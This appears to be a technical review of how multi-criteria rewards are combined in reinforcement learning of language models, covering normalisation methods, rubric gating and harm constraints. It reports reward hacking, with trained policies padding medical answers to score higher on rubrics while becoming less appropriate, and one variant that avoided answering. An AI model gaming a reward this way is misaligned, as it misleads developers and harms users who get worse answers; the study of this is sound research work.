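
Suppose three criteria have gains of 6, 2 and 1, and there is no noise. Answer $i$ meets the second and third criteria, and answer $j$ meets only the first. The first part is 3 × 1 / 3 = 1 in favour of $i$. The second part is (−1 − 2 − 3) / 3 = −2, so $j$ scores 1 higher although it meets fewer criteria. In the experiments with Mistral-7B, the original scores ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the second part favoured the better answer, but 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

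Rescaling every criterion to the same gain sets the second part to zero but, as described earlier, made the rankings less accurate, partly because dividing by a small gain magnifies the judge's noise. Unequal gains can be useful when a judge is more decisive about the criteria it can verify, because they give its more reliable verdicts more influence.

### Clipping the scores

The paper's own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores without equalising the gains. It sorts all the scores for each group of answers and splits them into a low cluster and a high one, choosing the split that puts the scores closest to their cluster's median. It then lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that median, and raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median.

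For example, one answer scores −2, 5 and 6 on three criteria and another scores 20, −3 and −4. A positive score means the judge rated the criterion as met, so the first answer meets two criteria and the second meets one. But the second has the higher total, 13 to 9. The split puts −4, −3 and −2 in the low cluster and 5, 6 and 20 in the high one, which gives limits of −3 and 6. After clipping, the first answer still totals 9 and the second totals 6 − 3 − 3 = 0.

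Clipping raised the share of groups ranked exactly right on both datasets and with both judges, but sometimes only slightly. The share rose from 75.3% with the original scores to 77.2% in one setting, and from 84.9% to 85.4% in another. The percentages imply that this dataset has 417 groups, so the second gain is two groups. The training results are more convincing. On WritingBench, a test of writing quality scored from 10 to 100, the starting model scored 43.3. Training on the original scores raised this to 45.8, training on the judge's probabilities to 48.5, and training on clipped scores to 52.2. Each figure for a trained model averages three runs that differed by well under a point.

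The paper also compares equal weights with the dataset's official weights and with weights learned by a small network. Across ten combinations of judge and scoring method, the official weights improved the exact rankings in four, worsened them in four and made no difference in two. The paper concludes that importance is an unreliable basis for weights. But the ranking it treats as correct counts how many criteria each answer meets, which makes all criteria equally important, so even weights that reflected importance perfectly would disagree with it. The learned weights did better in nine of the ten combinations because the network could learn to correct for the judge's biases, and this doesn't tell us how much each criterion should count.

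### Normalising each reward separately

Standard GRPO adds the weighted scores and then normalises only the total. It divides every output's total by the same number within a group, so the relative weights of the scores don't change. They can change if the software normalises the scores separately before adding them.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed normalising each part of the reward separately and then adding the results, because normalising the total discards information. Suppose a group has two outputs and the reward consists of two yes/no checks. If one output passes one check and the other passes none, GRPO, which normalises the total, gives them values of 0.71 and −0.71. If one passes both checks and the other passes none, GRPO gives the same values, although the gap is twice as large. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

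In this example, GRPO's problem is that it gives both prompts the same influence on training. It doesn't get the exchange rate between the two checks wrong. GDPO corrects the influence of each prompt, but it also changes the exchange rates. Its value for output $i$ is

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{ik}-\bar r_k}{s_k},$$

where $r_{ik}$ is the output's score on reward $k$, and $\bar r_k$ and $s_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of that reward in the group. A further normalisation across the whole batch divides everything by one number, so it doesn't affect the rates. The difference between two outputs is then

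$$A_i-A_j=\sum_k\frac{w_k}{s_k}\,(r_{ik}-r_{jk}),$$

and the effective weight of reward $k$ is $w_k/s_k$.

Suppose factuality and brevity scores are each divided by their standard deviation on a prompt, then added with equal weights. If the standard deviations are 0.1 for factuality and 0.5 for brevity, one point of factuality counts as much as five points of brevity. Gaining 0.1 in factuality and losing 0.3 in brevity then raises an output's combined score by 0.1/0.1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. On another prompt, where the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, the same exchange lowers the combined score by 2.8. Training would encourage the exchange on the first prompt and discourage it on the second, although no one has decided that brevity matters more on the second prompt.

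For yes/no checks, dividing by the standard deviation makes the effective weight depend on how many outputs fail. The standard deviation is largest when half of them fail and shrinks as failures become rarer or more common. In a group of 16, a fault that occurs once has about twice the effective weight of one that occurs eight times. This partly compensates for rarity, but rarity isn't a reason to think that each occurrence does more harm.

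### What the GDPO experiments found

Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 29.4% correctly after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. It exceeded the token limit on 6.5% of answers after GDPO and 10.8% after GRPO. GDPO did better on both measures, whereas changing only the relative weight of the two rewards would probably have improved one and worsened the other.

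The change in effective weights may still explain part of the result. After about 100 training steps, nearly all outputs met the length limit. Because overlong answers were then rare within a group, GDPO gave the length reward a larger effective weight than GRPO did. This fits GDPO's lower share of overlong answers, although Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to finer distinctions between outputs.

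They also tested how far the written weights affected the outcome. With a larger model, they kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. On AIME, this moved the share of overlong answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and not always upwards. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase. Keeping an answer short is so much easier than getting it right that the policy learned to do so at almost any weight. (Paying the length reward only for correct answers made the weights more predictable.)

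*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applied the same normalisation to image captions, with continuous scores for correctness, coverage of the image and writing quality. It reports better results than with GRPO, and it proves that GRPO can't distinguish between outputs with the same total reward, which it treats as a defect. If the weights express the intended exchange rates, though, outputs with the same total are equally good and should be treated the same. A method that favours one of them is using different exchange rates. That may be an improvement if the developer chose the weights carelessly, but otherwise it overrides the trade-off the developer intended.

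Dividing by a small standard deviation also magnifies noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward as true quality plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance in a group is then roughly $\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\tau^2$. If the standard deviation is 0.05 for true quality and 0.10 for noise, noise makes up 80% of the variance. Normalisation scales this reward up to the same size as one with hardly any noise.

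Their experiment tested GRPO's ordinary normalisation of one reward. Removing the division by the standard deviation raised the trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On mathematics, where answers were scored only as right or wrong, the division made little difference. The argument is at least as relevant to GDPO, because when outputs hardly differ on one error type and the judge scores it unreliably, GDPO gives that judge's mistakes as much influence as real differences on another error type.

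### Changing the step size without changing the rates

A method called CorrGRPO keeps the weighted total and changes only the divisor. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, start from the fact that the variance of a total is the sum of all the variances and covariances of its parts. A reward on a large scale can dominate that sum. In their example, four outputs have three rewards each. The first two rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and the third varies about nine times as much as either of them. The variance of the third reward alone makes up 91.1% of the total variance, so the divisor depends on little else. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations $\rho_{kl}$, which don't depend on scale:

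$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k(r_{ik}-\bar r_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l\rho_{kl}}}.$$

Here each $r_{ik}$ already includes its written weight. In the example, the divisor falls from 3.94 to 2.32, so the values of all four outputs become 1.7 times as large. The third reward still dominates the numerator, because neither GRPO nor CorrGRPO changes how much a point of each reward counts. GDPO would give a point of the first reward about nine times the effective weight of a point of the third. A developer who wants the third reward to count for less can lower its weight or use GDPO, but CorrGRPO alone won't help.

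CorrGRPO instead changes how strongly each prompt affects training, and its results suggest that this can matter a lot. Hu and colleagues trained coding models on seven weighted rewards, ranging from correct syntax to passing every test. With CorrGRPO, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 24.1% of a set of LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. CorrGRPO also had the best average over four coding tests at all four model sizes. In a task that weighted completing a user's request and resisting malicious instructions equally, it clearly improved the balance between the two for the smallest model. For the largest model, it made almost no difference on the test that resembled the training data.

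Part of the improvement in coding may come from smaller updates. The coding rewards have small weights, so none can have a standard deviation much above 0.3. If they are positively correlated, as most should be, every value is less than about a third as large under CorrGRPO as under GRPO. With CorrGRPO, unlike standard GRPO, doubling all the weights doubles the values, so the overall size of the weights affects training as well as their ratios.

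### The case for equal spread

Work on moral uncertainty offers a serious argument for giving every score the same spread. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might want to choose the action with the highest expected value across theories, but the theories have no common unit. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord propose a principle of equal say, under which theories that seem equally likely should have equal influence on decisions. They tentatively argue that the best way to achieve this is to rescale the theories so that their values all have the same variance across the available options.

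They give two arguments for choosing the variance. The first uses neutral theories, which give every option the same value and so have no influence on any choice. If each theory is a point whose coordinates are the values it gives to the options, its distance from the nearest neutral theory is proportional to its standard deviation. Equal standard deviations therefore put all theories equally far from having no influence. (Other distance measures would favour equalising the range or the average deviation from the median.) The second argument treats theories as voters. With equal variances, a slight increase in any theory's probability improves the decision by the same amount, as measured by that theory.

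They reject the simpler method of giving every theory the same range from worst to best, because it gives too much influence to a theory that puts almost all options at one of two extremes. Suppose someone has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion lives of agony. With equal ranges, a lie is as bad under the first theory as that outcome is under the second. The person must then refuse to lie to a murderer, even to save their family.

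Reward scores can have the same problem. A yes/no check that half of all outputs pass has a standard deviation of 0.5. A judge's rating on a scale from 0 to 1 might have a standard deviation of only 0.05 because most outputs score about 0.7. Both scores have the same range, but typical differences on the check are ten times as large. A developer who doesn't know the relative importance of the two criteria could reasonably correct for this difference in spread.

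But Cotton-Barratt and colleagues don't support normalising afresh for each choice, which is roughly what GDPO does for each prompt. One of their objections is that this leads to circular recommendations. Suppose three outputs rank A, B, C on factuality, B, C, A on relevance, and C, A, B on completeness. In a group of two outputs, GDPO scales the gap on every score to the same size, so with equal weights the output that is better on two of the three scores wins. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. In larger groups, the size of each gap affects the result, but how two outputs compare still depends on the others in the group.

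Their more important objection is that separate normalisation obscures how serious the errors are. One output on a question about drug doses may be dangerously wrong and another right, while outputs on a question about a poem may differ only in whether they get a publication date right. If the factuality scores are graded by harm, they vary much more on the first question, and normalising within each prompt removes this difference.

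They prefer to use one standard deviation per score, measured over all the prompts the model might face. They also argue for keeping it fixed as the decision-maker learns more. For a reward, this would mean estimating each standard deviation before training and not updating it afterwards. Wu and colleagues effectively did this for the completeness score by dividing it by a constant.

A fixed standard deviation $s_k$ also lets the developer choose how much a point of each score counts relative to the others. If one point of score $k$ should count for $v_k$, the right weight on the normalised score is $w_k=v_ks_k$. Under GDPO, $s_k$ differs between prompts, so no constant weight gives the intended value for every prompt. The principle of equal say assumes that the developer has no grounds for ranking the errors. If false statements do more harm than clumsy sentences, the two shouldn't have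 equal influence. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the objection that fairness is owed to people and not to theories, which applies even more strongly to error types.

### Errors that nobody scored

Errors that no score covers have an implicit weight of zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses when such omissions lead to bad outcomes. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and an AI system optimises a reward that depends on only some of them. Improving any attribute uses limited resources, so the system can earn more reward by lowering an omitted attribute and spending the freed resources on a rewarded one. If the system settles on a final state, every omitted attribute therefore ends up at its lowest possible level.

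One of their examples is a content recommendation system whose designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. If all four are at 5, the total value is 20. A system rewarded only for revenue and engagement does best by raising both to about 7.1 and letting the other two fall to zero. This raises the reward from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the total value from 20 to 14.1.

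Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. Let $U$ be the person's utility, and let $C(s)\le 0$ mean that state $s$ is possible. Both functions are continuous and increase with every attribute. Suppose that for every number $u$, the set

$$\{s: C(s)\le 0 \text{ and } U(s)\ge u\}$$

is compact. In practical terms, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than $u$. Then for any continuous reward that increases with the attributes it includes and omits at least one, fully optimising the reward eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds, so without this compactness the result isn't guaranteed. One set of sufficient conditions is that the benefits and costs of the attributes simply add up, and that each further unit of an attribute brings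 less and less benefit for its cost.

Language model training meets these assumptions only partly. An answer has limited space, so more detail can crowd out warnings or explanations. But some qualities improve together, so training on them can also improve one that was omitted. Developers also stop training long before the reward reaches its maximum, and the drift penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model. The theorem is therefore better read as a warning about strong optimisation than as a forecast for every omitted criterion. The effect was milder in the ablation by Wu and colleagues, where most sentences still passed as factual when they left out the factuality model.

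Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is to improve the scored attributes while holding the others constant. If the system can do this, any increase in a suitably chosen reward is a real improvement. The drift penalty is a crude version of this remedy because it discourages all changes in the output, including good ones. The second remedy is to update the reward as the outputs change. At each update, a designer who can score only a few attributes should choose those where a unit of resources currently does the most good. The proof that this works applies only to small changes and assumes that the system doesn't waste resources. One way to apply this to a language model is to read a sample of outputs at each stage of training, look for faults that no score covers, and add a score when one of them becomes common or serious.

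### An index with unintended prices

The United Nations' Human Development Index is a well-documented case of exchange rates that nobody chose. It combines life expectancy, schooling and income into one number for each country. Until 2010 it used the arithmetic mean of the three rescaled scores. The UN Development Programme then switched to the geometric mean, so that a country could no longer offset a low score on one component with a higher score on another at a constant rate.

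In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) calculated how much extra income per person would offset the loss of one year of life expectancy under the new formula. The answer was 51 cents a year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. The highest value was more than 17,000 times the lowest, while average income differed by a factor of only 460. A policy that shortened the average Zimbabwean life by a year and raised annual income by 52 cents per person would have increased Zimbabwe's score on the index.

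The value is low because, in a geometric mean, a small percentage fall in one score is offset by roughly the same percentage rise in another. Suppose a very poor country has an income score of 0.01 and a longevity score of 0.40. Losing a year of life expectancy might lower the longevity score by 0.016, or 4%. A 4% rise in the income score, which is only 0.0004, would roughly offset that loss. The designers wanted to make it harder to compensate for a low score, but they also made tiny increases in a very low score extremely valuable.

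Francisco Rodríguez, who defended the index, argued that its trade-offs were irrelevant and that even calculating them was incorrect. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replied that this contradicted the reason for changing the formula, which was that the old index's trade-offs were constant. Ravallion seems right, because a formula that combines several scores sets trade-offs between them whether or not its designers intend it, and if they refuse to calculate those trade-offs, nobody checks them.

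An index with odd trade-offs can still rank countries sensibly. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that the alternative index Ravallion favoured has more sensible trade-offs, but that the official index ranks countries more sensibly. A ranking compares countries as they are, and few real countries differ by one year of life expectancy and 52 cents of income. But a policy in training, like a government trying to raise its score by any available means, can find the trade-offs that the formula weights badly, even if they are rare in the data the developer used to check the reward.

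### When equal weights are good enough

Researchers disagree about how much exact weights matter. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that simple sums with equal weights often predict outcomes about as well as sums with carefully fitted weights, and better than expert judgement. The predictors do have to be on comparable scales and point in the right direction. Fitted weights can even do worse on new cases, because they partly fit noise in a small sample. In Taechoyotin and Acuna's peer-review model, for example, fitted weights gave worse reviews than equal ones.

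The argument is strongest when the scores rise and fall together. Ghislandi, Sanderson and Scherbov (2018), in *A Simple Measure of Human Development*, built an indicator from ages at death, without using income or schooling. It still had a correlation of 0.93 with the full Human Development Index. Richer countries tend to have more schooling and longer lives, so almost any positive weights would rank most countries similarly.

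Suppose two scores have the same standard deviation, but the first matters three times as much as the second. The table shows how far this protection extends in that case, measured by how closely a total with equal weights follows the total with the right weights.

| Correlation between the two scores | Correlation between the two totals |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.89 |
| −0.8 | 0.55 |

When two scores have a strong positive correlation, equal weights work almost as well as the right ones. If one score tends to fall when the other rises, equal weights often rank outputs differently from the right weights. At a correlation of −1, equal weights give every output the same total, even though some outputs are much better than others.

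Training tends to move a policy towards this last situation. At first, many changes improve several scores at once, and any reasonable weights encourage them. Once the policy has made those changes, the remaining ways to improve one score more often lower another. In the mathematics experiment by Liu and colleagues, the conflict appeared early, and correctness fell while the policy was learning to give short answers. Correlations between scores on the starting model's outputs can therefore make equal weights look safer than they will be later in training.

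A developer can find the implicit rates by taking outputs with known errors, correcting one error at a time and recording how much the combined reward changes after any normalisation. If correcting a false sentence raises the reward by 0.2 and supplying a missing fact raises it by 0.4, one missing fact counts as much as two false sentences, regardless of the weights in the settings. With GDPO, the developer should repeat the test on several prompts, because the rate may differ between them. The test is also worth repeating later in training, because the policy's outputs will have different errors and a different spread of scores.

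## When good scores make up for a serious error

Even if the effective weights are the ones the developer intended, a weighted sum lets an answer make up for a serious error with enough small merits. Decision analysts call this compensation. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and 1 point for each piece of minor advice, such as drinking water. An answer that gives five pieces of minor advice but doesn't mention an ambulance gets the same score as one that only says to call an ambulance. Compensation is often reasonable, since most readers would put up with a clumsy sentence to get a missing fact, but a weighted sum allows it for every criterion, including those where an error is serious.

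### When a sum is justified

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives the standard condition, called preferential independence, which is that how we would trade some criteria against each other must not depend on the levels of the rest. If there are at least three criteria and this holds for every subset of them, some way of scoring each criterion separately and adding the scores will rank the options correctly. The developer can check this by asking whether improving one criterion would be worth as much if the others were much better or much worse.

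How much one part of an answer matters often depends on whether another part is right. If an answer recommends the wrong medicine, getting the dose right is nearly worthless, but adding up the scores gives the dose as much credit as if the medicine were right.

Training requires a stricter condition, because it averages the reward over many outputs. Suppose one policy gets both the medicine and the dose right in half of its answers and both wrong in the other half. A second policy gets only the medicine right in half of its answers and only the dose right in the other half. Any weighted sum gives the two policies the same average reward, although the first helps half of its users and the second helps nobody. Keeney and Raiffa use the term "additive independence" for the condition under which such policies are equally good. When it fails as clearly as it does here, the simplest remedy is to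 replace the two criteria with a single criterion that is met only when both the medicine and the dose are right.

### An option that no weights select

Suppose three answers score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) for accuracy and completeness. With a weight of $w$ on accuracy and $1-w$ on completeness, their totals are $w$, $1-w$ and 0.4. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so the third answer never has the highest total, even if it is the only one a reader could use. An answer scoring (0.6, 0.6) would have the highest total at any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6.

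If the policy picks between the first two answers at random with equal probability, its scores average (0.5, 0.5), which beats the third answer on both. If only averages matter, using the sum loses nothing. But each reader gets only one answer, and with this policy that answer is always either entirely inaccurate or entirely incomplete.

A formula that gives less credit for each further improvement in a score can select the balanced answer. If we add the square roots of the scores, the balanced answer gets 1.26, while the other two answers, and any mixture of them, get 1.

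### Higher scores and worse medical answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a study from September 2026, found that compensation can do considerable damage in practice. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with GRPO, using rubrics of roughly 20 to 30 criteria combined in the standard weighted sum. It measured the result with two scores out of 100. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's rubrics for individual conversations, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states that the patient needs emergency care.

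Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The answers became about four times as long. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care not be buried in text. A model twice the size showed the same pattern. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early. In a repeat of the training, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

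The study's remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria hold:

$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}.$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $\tilde w_k$ is the sum of the absolute values of their weights. A language model rewrites each group as a short description ending with a failure clause, which names a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. A simpler version keeps the criteria's original wording and adds only an instruction to the judge that all criteria in a group must hold.

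The study identified the incentives before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording the average change in reward, in points out of 100.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Mention only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
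| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

When the scores are summed, an answer that drops its key advice and names one more item gains about 6 points, if the two effects are additive. The penalty for dropping the advice is no larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Grouping removes the reward for the extra item, but it doesn't increase the penalty for dropping the key advice. This may be because the group had often failed already, so dropping the advice couldn't lower its score further.

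This test takes few resources, and any developer with a rubric and a judge could run it before training. The study then reports results for models trained with different versions of the reward, each averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
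| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

The reweighting tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed formatting and duplicate criteria from the sum, and penalised needless tests. If all criteria had started with equal weights, this would have raised the critical ones from about 14% of the total positive weight to 38%. The change didn't help, but the study tested only one set of new weights, so a much larger weight on the critical criteria might have done better. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about one point.

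Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. A holistic score, for which the judge reads the whole list and rates the answer from 1 to 10, recovered slightly more, and so did ProRubric with partial credit for each group. All-or-nothing groups are therefore not essential. In all of these versions, no criterion earns points separately.

### Limits of the ProRubric result

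Every version in the table scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, because it adds the groups' scores together, so extra material can still earn credit in another group. A penalty for drifting from the starting model helped ProRubric more than it helped the sum. At one setting, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the sum scored 27.9 and 27.7.

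Ordinary fine-tuning did better than any of these rewards on the medical measures. Fine-tuning the same model on example answers, each chosen as the highest-scoring of six under the rubric, raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, the fine-tuned model lost more on exam questions in medicine and science. The medical results suggest that a rubric can be good enough for choosing among finished answers and still be a poor target for reinforcement learning.

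A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded the responses. Its agreement with physicians' labels was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. On complex responses, its agreement was 0.45 and the physicians' was 0.57. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, the measured loss of appropriateness was much smaller, 8.2 points instead of 28.1. The evidence that appropriateness fell is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much it fell.

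The effect also depends on the subject. On a separate set of general criteria, training on the sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. The study doesn't explain the improvement in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording matters there too.

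### Compensation or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues had found a similar reversal in May 2026 and explained it differently. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a model on medical and science rubrics with a strong judge. Evaluators that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while evaluators without it preferred the untrained one. The gains were mostly in completeness and in criteria that check whether something is present, while factual correctness, relevance and conciseness declined. They attribute the reversal to rubrics that left important failures unspecified. If no criterion mentions padding, neither summing the scores nor gating them can penalise it.

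ProRubric's experiments partly support this view. One criterion tested required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Adding it to the plain sum raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping the original criteria did. Adding it to ProRubric raised the score from 36.8 to 43.1. The comparison favors the new criterion because it measures almost the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the evaluation.

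Some of the other improvements may come from better specification. ProRubric's failure clauses describe faults missing from the original rubric, and a judge giving a holistic score can mark an answer down for rambling even if no criterion forbids it. The clearest evidence for the compensation explanation is the version that grouped the criteria without rewriting them, which recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points. Both explanations are probably right, so a developer who sees this pattern should look for missing criteria as well as change the formula.

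### Gates on essential criteria

A gate withholds the whole reward if an answer fails an essential criterion. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do banking work, uses the simplest form:

$$r=G\,\frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if the output meets criterion $i$, and $G$ is 1 if it meets every applicable mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. When $G = 1$, meeting some of the other criteria can still make up for failing others.

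Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, used a slightly more lenient gate to train a model that answers questions about images. The reward is zero if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. Across 15 benchmarks, their method scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than training that rewarded only correct final answers, depending on the training data. They also changed how the judge checked answers and how the software scaled the scores, so it is unclear how much the gate contributed.

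Before applying the gate, the software stretches each criterion's scores within a group of outputs, so whether an answer passes can depend on the other answers in its group. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 on two essential criteria and another answer in the group scores 1.0 on both. If 0.9 is the lowest score in the group and above the pass threshold, the software changes it to 0.5, which counts as partly met. The first answer then has two partly met essential criteria and gets a reward of zero. If every answer in the group had scored 0.9, it would have passed with full marks.

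A gate can also cover only part of the reward. In *RUBAS*, an agent that violates a strict criterion gets a penalty score on one dimension, such as tool use, which is then added to the other dimensions' scores as usual. RUBAS lowered Qwen3-8B's average risk score to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for an all-or-nothing reward based on simple rules. On another model, the all-or-nothing reward made training break down, and the model could no longer call tools. Those rules checked only crude signs, such as whether the agent refused or used any tool, so their content may have been as much of a problem as their strictness.

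### Conditioned rewards

A conditioned reward pays for one quality only if another has reached a threshold. Liu and colleagues used this approach in their mathematics experiments. With separate, equally weighted rewards for correctness and length, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. Halving the weight on length had made little difference, so they changed the reward itself:

$$\tilde r_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer is short and correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

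A wrong answer now scores 0, a long correct answer scores 1, and a short correct answer scores 2. The table shows the results for a model with 7 billion parameters on the mathematics competition AIME.

| Training | Correct answers | Answers over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
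| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Conditioning the length reward on correctness raised accuracy with both methods, and with GDPO the model became more accurate than it had been before training. Conditioning also led to more overlong answers, which is a sensible tradeoff if correctness matters most. On problems where every sampled answer is wrong, the conditioned reward provides no training signal about length, because none of those answers can receive it.

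### Dependency graphs

A rubric may contain many such conditions. Credit for using evidence well should depend on the facts being right, and a penalty for leaving out a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, had a language model draw these links as a graph for each rubric. Their method, GEAR, then reduces the credit for a criterion when the criteria it depends on, called its parents, are in doubt:

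$$a_i=s_i\prod_{j}\bigl[1-(1-\lambda_j)(1-a_j)\bigr].$$

Here $s_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, $a_i$ is the adjusted score, and the product runs over the criterion's parents. The number $\lambda_j$ is the share of the credit that remains if parent $j$ scores 0. Lv and colleagues set this share to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies. Suppose an answer scores 0.9 for its use of evidence but 0.3 for getting the facts right. If getting the facts right is a strong prerequisite for the use of evidence, the 0.9 falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.40.

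The links also make the parent criterion count for more. Suppose the facts have a weight of 3, and two fully met criteria, each with a weight of 2, depend strongly (0.8) on them. An answer that gets the facts wrong then loses 3 + 2 × 2 × 0.8 = 6.2 points. If it didn't meet the two dependent criteria anyway, it loses only 3.

On three benchmarks for medicine, writing and law, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 72.6 with GEAR and 66.4 with a plain sum. Using the same graph as a strict gate gave 64.0. The gate removed all false credit, but also a lot of deserved credit when the judge was unsure about a parent. A graph with randomly placed links did slightly worse than no graph on the medical test, so it matters which links the graph contains.

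Writing the conditions into the criteria and keeping the plain sum gave a little over half of GEAR's improvement, averaged over two models. For a short rubric, that may be enough. The graph adds only about 4 milliseconds per answer during training, but someone has to build and check it for each rubric. Human annotators found 91.7% of a sample of 180 links valid, but they didn't measure how many links were missing.

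### Curved scores and products

A concave transformation, like the square root in the example with three answers, makes each further improvement in a score count for less. Maura-Rivero and colleagues applied one to harmlessness that doubles scores below 0 and takes a logarithm above 0. One more point of harmlessness therefore counts as much as 2 points of helpfulness when the harmlessness score is below 0, about 1 point just above 0, and 0.25 points at a score of 3. Enough helpfulness can still make up for serious harm. A harmlessness score of −3 subtracts 6 points, which 6 points of helpfulness can offset.

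When they removed the doubling below 0, the policy became much less helpful because it often avoided answering. This is puzzling, since a smaller penalty for harm should have given it less reason to avoid answering. When they removed the logarithm instead, the results changed only slightly. Their main result favoured the transformation, but it isn't clear that it worked for the reason they had in mind.

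Multiplying the scores favours balance more strongly, because a zero on any one score makes the product zero. With yes/no checks, the product is zero unless the output passes every check. Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, compared adding and multiplying the rewards for format and accuracy on science questions. Multiplying raised one model's overall score from 41.4 to 44.4, but lowered another's from 63.2 to 54.3 and a third's from 68.7 to 67.6.

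Their own method, which scored higher than both formulas on all three models, uses a separate version of the policy for each reward and combines the versions when the model writes an answer. The user can therefore change the balance between the rewards without retraining, but still has to choose how much each version counts.

### Constraints on harm

Training can set a limit on harm instead of giving it a weight. Dai, Pan and colleagues introduced this approach for language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They trained one model to score helpfulness and another, the cost model, to score harm. They also had annotators label answers as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it. Zero therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which it doesn't do in scores trained only on comparisons.

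The original aim was to make the model as helpful as possible while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every possible answer, Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C]+d\le 0.$$

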